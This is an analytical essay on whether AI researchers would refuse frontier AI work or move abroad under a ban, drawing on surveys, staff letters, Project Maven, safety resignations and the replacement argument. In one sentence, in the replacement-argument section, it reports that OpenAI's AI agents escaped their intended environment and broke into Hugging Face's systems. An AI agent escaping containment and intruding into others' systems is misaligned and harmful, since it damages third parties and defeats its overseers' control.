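Many of the people worried about frontier AI research work on it themselves, including the employees who signed the July 2026 request for pacing tools. Supporting slower progress doesn't mean accepting a ban, and some signatories might still take a job abroad if one country acted alone. But a restriction should drive fewer researchers away if some of them think it is justified than if nearly all of them resent it.

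## Evidence on whether AI researchers would refuse the work

In surveys, many AI researchers say they would decline some kinds of work. Thousands have signed petitions, but far fewer have resigned, and several of the best-known people who resigned took another job in AI soon afterwards. Most objected to a customer, a weapon or their employer's conduct, not to making AI more capable. After a ban, someone who objected only to one employer could accept a job abroad, but someone who objected to frontier AI itself would refuse such work in any country.

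### What researchers say they would do

The team that asked conference authors about migration in 2019 also asked them about military work, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers. Each of the 524 respondents considered two of three topics, chosen at random: lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without further human input; surveillance tools for intelligence agencies; and software for military logistics. They said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on each topic. Those who opposed work on a topic were asked to imagine that their own organisation had taken it up, and then asked, "Which, if any, of the following actions would you take?"

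Of the people asked about the weapons, 58% strongly opposed the work, compared with 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. Of those who opposed work on the weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would "resign or threaten to resign". Those who would resign or threaten to were 31% of everyone asked about the weapons, or about 110 of 350 people, with a margin of error of about five points.

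The 31% probably overstates how many would resign. The answer combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. About 80% of respondents worked in universities, which rarely ask machine learning researchers to build weapons, so most were imagining a choice they were unlikely to face. Researchers also seem to have overestimated their chance of moving abroad, even though that is a more familiar decision.

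Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, surveyed people more likely to face the choice. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies in spring 2020, and 160 (4%) responded. The main question was whether they felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and under a quarter negative. CSET, which ran the survey, reported that only 7% were extremely negative.

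Aiken and colleagues also described one of five imaginary contracts to each respondent. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets for US soldiers, 42% were. Respondents then said what they would do if their employer bid for the contract. For the battlefield projects, the most common answer was to avoid working on them. Across all five contracts, resigning or threatening to resign was among the least common answers.

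The two surveys differ on resignation partly because one described a headset and the other a weapon that picks its own targets, which is more alarming. Only 46 of the CSET respondents read about a battlefield project. They could also refuse more easily, since most worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, where someone can usually switch projects without leaving. A small laboratory that moved abroad to build frontier models would have few other projects for its researchers to switch to.

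More recent surveys cover frontier AI but not refusal to work on it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A researcher could hold both views and still work on frontier models until everyone else agreed to stop.

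*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but none of the 14 core questions was about whether they would decline to work on it. The interviewers asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them, and sometimes about a treaty to stop AI systems copying or improving themselves autonomously. Interviewees were split on red lines, and almost all favoured measures to make the work more transparent.

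Field and colleagues also found that staff at frontier companies regularly discussed runaway AI progress, and their leaders encouraged this, while academics were more sceptical. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join these companies. If so, many of the people who take the danger most seriously have chosen to work on the technology, and a high level of worry at a company is a poor guide to how many of its staff would refuse the work.

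### Signatures and anonymous criticism

The July request for tools to pace AI development was a staff statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 names. The count had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The copied list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees in late 2025 and OpenAI had more than 3,000 in mid-2025, so at most about a quarter of Anthropic's staff and a ninth of OpenAI's had signed. The true shares are probably lower, because both companies have grown. Google and Meta employ too many people outside AI for a percentage of their staff to be useful.

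Signing carried little risk for most people, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously. The signatories did not promise to stop doing anything, and several of them work on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model.

Many signatories may want a restriction on everyone but see little point in stopping alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Company leaders reason similarly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A ban in one country would leave foreign companies free to continue, so a signature is weak evidence that someone would turn down a job at one of them.

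In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed another staff letter, urging their own companies to keep the same limits. TechCrunch counted more than 300 signatories from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI on 27 February. The signatories objected to particular uses and could still be willing to build a more powerful model.

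A promise to stop work would be much stronger evidence. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes asking laboratory staff whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge, as a first step towards a coordinated work stoppage. A pledge that took effect only if, say, half of a laboratory's researchers signed would protect signers from giving up their careers for nothing. The answers would also show how many people would refuse if their colleagues did.

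Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates but did not estimate how many employees share this view. Two dozen people would be about 0.5% of the companies' combined staff, even if all of them were employees.

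Opposing a release is also different from opposing the research. One option under debate at both companies is to keep future models for internal use, and the people building them would then keep their jobs. Other insiders told Mills that companies should stop training new models entirely. These insiders are the most likely to accept a ban, but they were apparently still a minority in the debate, and Mills does not report that any of them had stopped work.

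### Project Maven

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. They made up about 3.5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". Unlike the signatories of the 2026 pacing statement, they openly opposed a decision by their own management. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned.

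Google let the contract lapse and said it would not build AI for weapons. Many researchers elsewhere approved. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues the following year, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. Such a small share of employees may have prevailed because a company that competes for scarce staff has to consider the opinions of people it may want to hire.

The protesters changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Some Microsoft employees urged the company to withdraw its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, but it refused and won the contract in October 2019.

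| Action | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons, 2019 | about 110 of 350 | 31% |
| Signed the pacing statement at OpenAI, 2026 | 330 of more than 3,000 | under 11% |
| Signed the Maven letter at Google, 2018 | more than 3,000 of about 85,000 | about 3.5% |
| Resigned from Google over Maven, 2018 | about 12 of about 85,000 | about 0.01% |

The groups are too different for an exact comparison, and most Google employees did not work on AI. But only about one in 250 Maven signatories resigned. More might have resigned if Google had renewed the contract, since most signatories got what they wanted before they had to decide whether to leave.

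### Resignations over safety

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later he joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, to continue similar research. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and the company now trains some of the world's most capable models.

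Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to give up more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he went on to forecast AI progress at a non-profit. Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the 30 or so people working on long-term safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024. That is a far larger share than resigned over Maven, but people left for various reasons, and some went to other AI companies.

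More resignations followed in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February, warning that "the world is in peril" and saying he hoped to study poetry. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites a September TechCrunch report about an Anthropic researcher who quit and warned against self-improving AI.

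TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that several chief executives called for a slowdown after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned that month. The resignation may have added to the pressure, but Amodei had already signed the pacing statement in July.

These cases show that some people will give up money, status or a career on principle, but not how common such people are. Journalists report the resignations of well-known researchers who explain themselves, while an engineer who quietly declines a job offer from a frontier laboratory never appears in the news. People with the strongest objections may also never have applied, so refusal looks rarer than it is.

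### Moving on principle

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon University, one of the leading American centres for AI, for the University of Toronto in 1987. He disliked the Reagan government's policies and did not want military money, which paid for much of American AI research. A Canadian research institute also offered him funding and time for his own work. He continued the same research in Toronto, where he and two students built AlexNet in 2012, the image recognition system that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks.

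Researchers' principles can lead them to move their work abroad as well as stop them from doing so. Hinton objected to a government and its funding, so moving abroad solved his problem. A similar researcher today might leave a country because they thought its ban on frontier AI was unjust.

Yao Shunyu, the researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of the decision. Yao had been at Anthropic for less than a year and joined Google DeepMind within weeks of leaving. Yao refused to work for one company, and a foreign laboratory that was friendlier towards China might have suited Yao just as well.

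### How refusal could weaken a relocated team

Refusal could stop a laboratory from moving even if most of its staff were willing to go. Suppose its methods depend on ten specialities, with three experts in each. A foreign company offers jobs to all 30, and everyone accepts except those who object to the work. The team can continue if at least one expert in each speciality comes. If the experts decide independently, the chance of a gap rises steeply with the share who refuse:

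| Share who refuse | Chance that at least one speciality is missing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 91% |

Close colleagues rarely decide independently, though. If the three experts in each speciality always made the same choice, a refusal rate of 10% would leave at least one speciality with no expert 65% of the time. Thirty objectors scattered across a large laboratory might therefore matter less than one small group that stayed behind together.

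The numbers are invented, and a real employer could train someone to fill a gap, though this might take a year or more at a new laboratory in a country with few AI researchers. An established Chinese laboratory probably already has its own experts in most specialities, so it would lose little if a few Americans refused.

Local staff might also have fewer objections. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there generally think an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, is years away. The professor also said that Chinese companies mainly want to make money from applications. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative because they are based on few interviews.

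Refusal would also change who was on the team, because the people most worried about safety are the most likely to stay behind, as Belrose predicted. A relocated laboratory might then work more slowly but take more risks. Whether that is better than a faster, more careful laboratory depends on how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from carelessness.

### The replacement argument

In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the familiar excuse that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Many people who think frontier AI is dangerous give a version of this argument for continuing to build it. If a researcher would contribute 100 units of progress and the next applicant 90, refusing the job slows the lab by only 10 units, but the researcher gives up the whole salary.

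Some people argue that careful people should take these jobs because whoever took their place might be reckless. Anthropic justifies its existence in a similar way, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

The pay offered to the best researchers suggests that they are harder to replace than the argument assumes. Meta would have had little reason to offer some people $100 million if the next candidate were nearly as good. Part of that money may have been for knowledge of a competitor's methods, which is also hard to replace. The substitute usually leaves another job, so a second employer has to find someone, and after all the moves the field has one researcher fewer. The argument is much stronger for a junior engineer with hundreds of qualified rivals than for one of the few people who can fix a failing training run.

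It also overlooks that a public resignation can persuade colleagues to leave or give a government a reason to act. The Maven protesters failed to stop the project, but for several years they changed what Google was willing to sell.

Whether careful people do more good inside a laboratory depends on how much influence they have. Leike said that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. But senior staff can sometimes slow development. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development the month before, but only after its AI agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

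In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. A person who judges actions only by their results would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked George's special responsibility for what he does himself. People who share Williams's view may refuse such work even when they are sure that someone will replace them.

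A ban would weaken the replacement argument for jobs at home, since nobody else could lawfully take them, but not for jobs abroad. A safety researcher who believed a foreign laboratory would go ahead regardless might even feel a duty to join it. People who now stay at frontier companies because of the replacement argument could therefore be more likely to follow the work abroad than colleagues who stay for the salary and would be just as happy in a well-paid medical AI job.

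### Whether a ban would change what researchers find acceptable

A law can change behaviour simply because people fear prosecution. It could also persuade researchers that the work is wrong, or at least make them embarrassed to tell friends they do it. Only this second effect would last if a researcher moved to a country where the work was legal.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Field and colleagues asked whether a legal ban would change researchers' views. Zhang and colleagues did ask respondents how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. International scientific organisations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. Researchers might therefore be more willing to accept a ban that many countries adopted on scientific advice than one that a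 single government imposed for national security reasons.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists generally complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. Their response may not predict what AI researchers would do, because scientists had proposed the pause themselves, it lasted only about seven months, and there was little money to lose.

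The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Many did not know the purpose of their work. Ken Alibek, a senior manager, knew the purpose and knew about the ban. He took part anyway because he believed, as he later wrote in *Biohazard* (1999), that the Americans were running a secret programme too.

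Staff at frontier AI laboratories already cite competition as a reason for continuing their work, so their attitude to a ban may depend on whether they believe foreign laboratories are obeying it. A survey could test this by telling a random half of respondents that only the United States had banned the work, and the other half that China had accepted the same ban and inspectors were checking both countries. If far more people in the second group said they would turn down an offer from a third country, this would indicate that a wider ban makes researchers less willing to do the work, as well as leaving them fewer places to do it.
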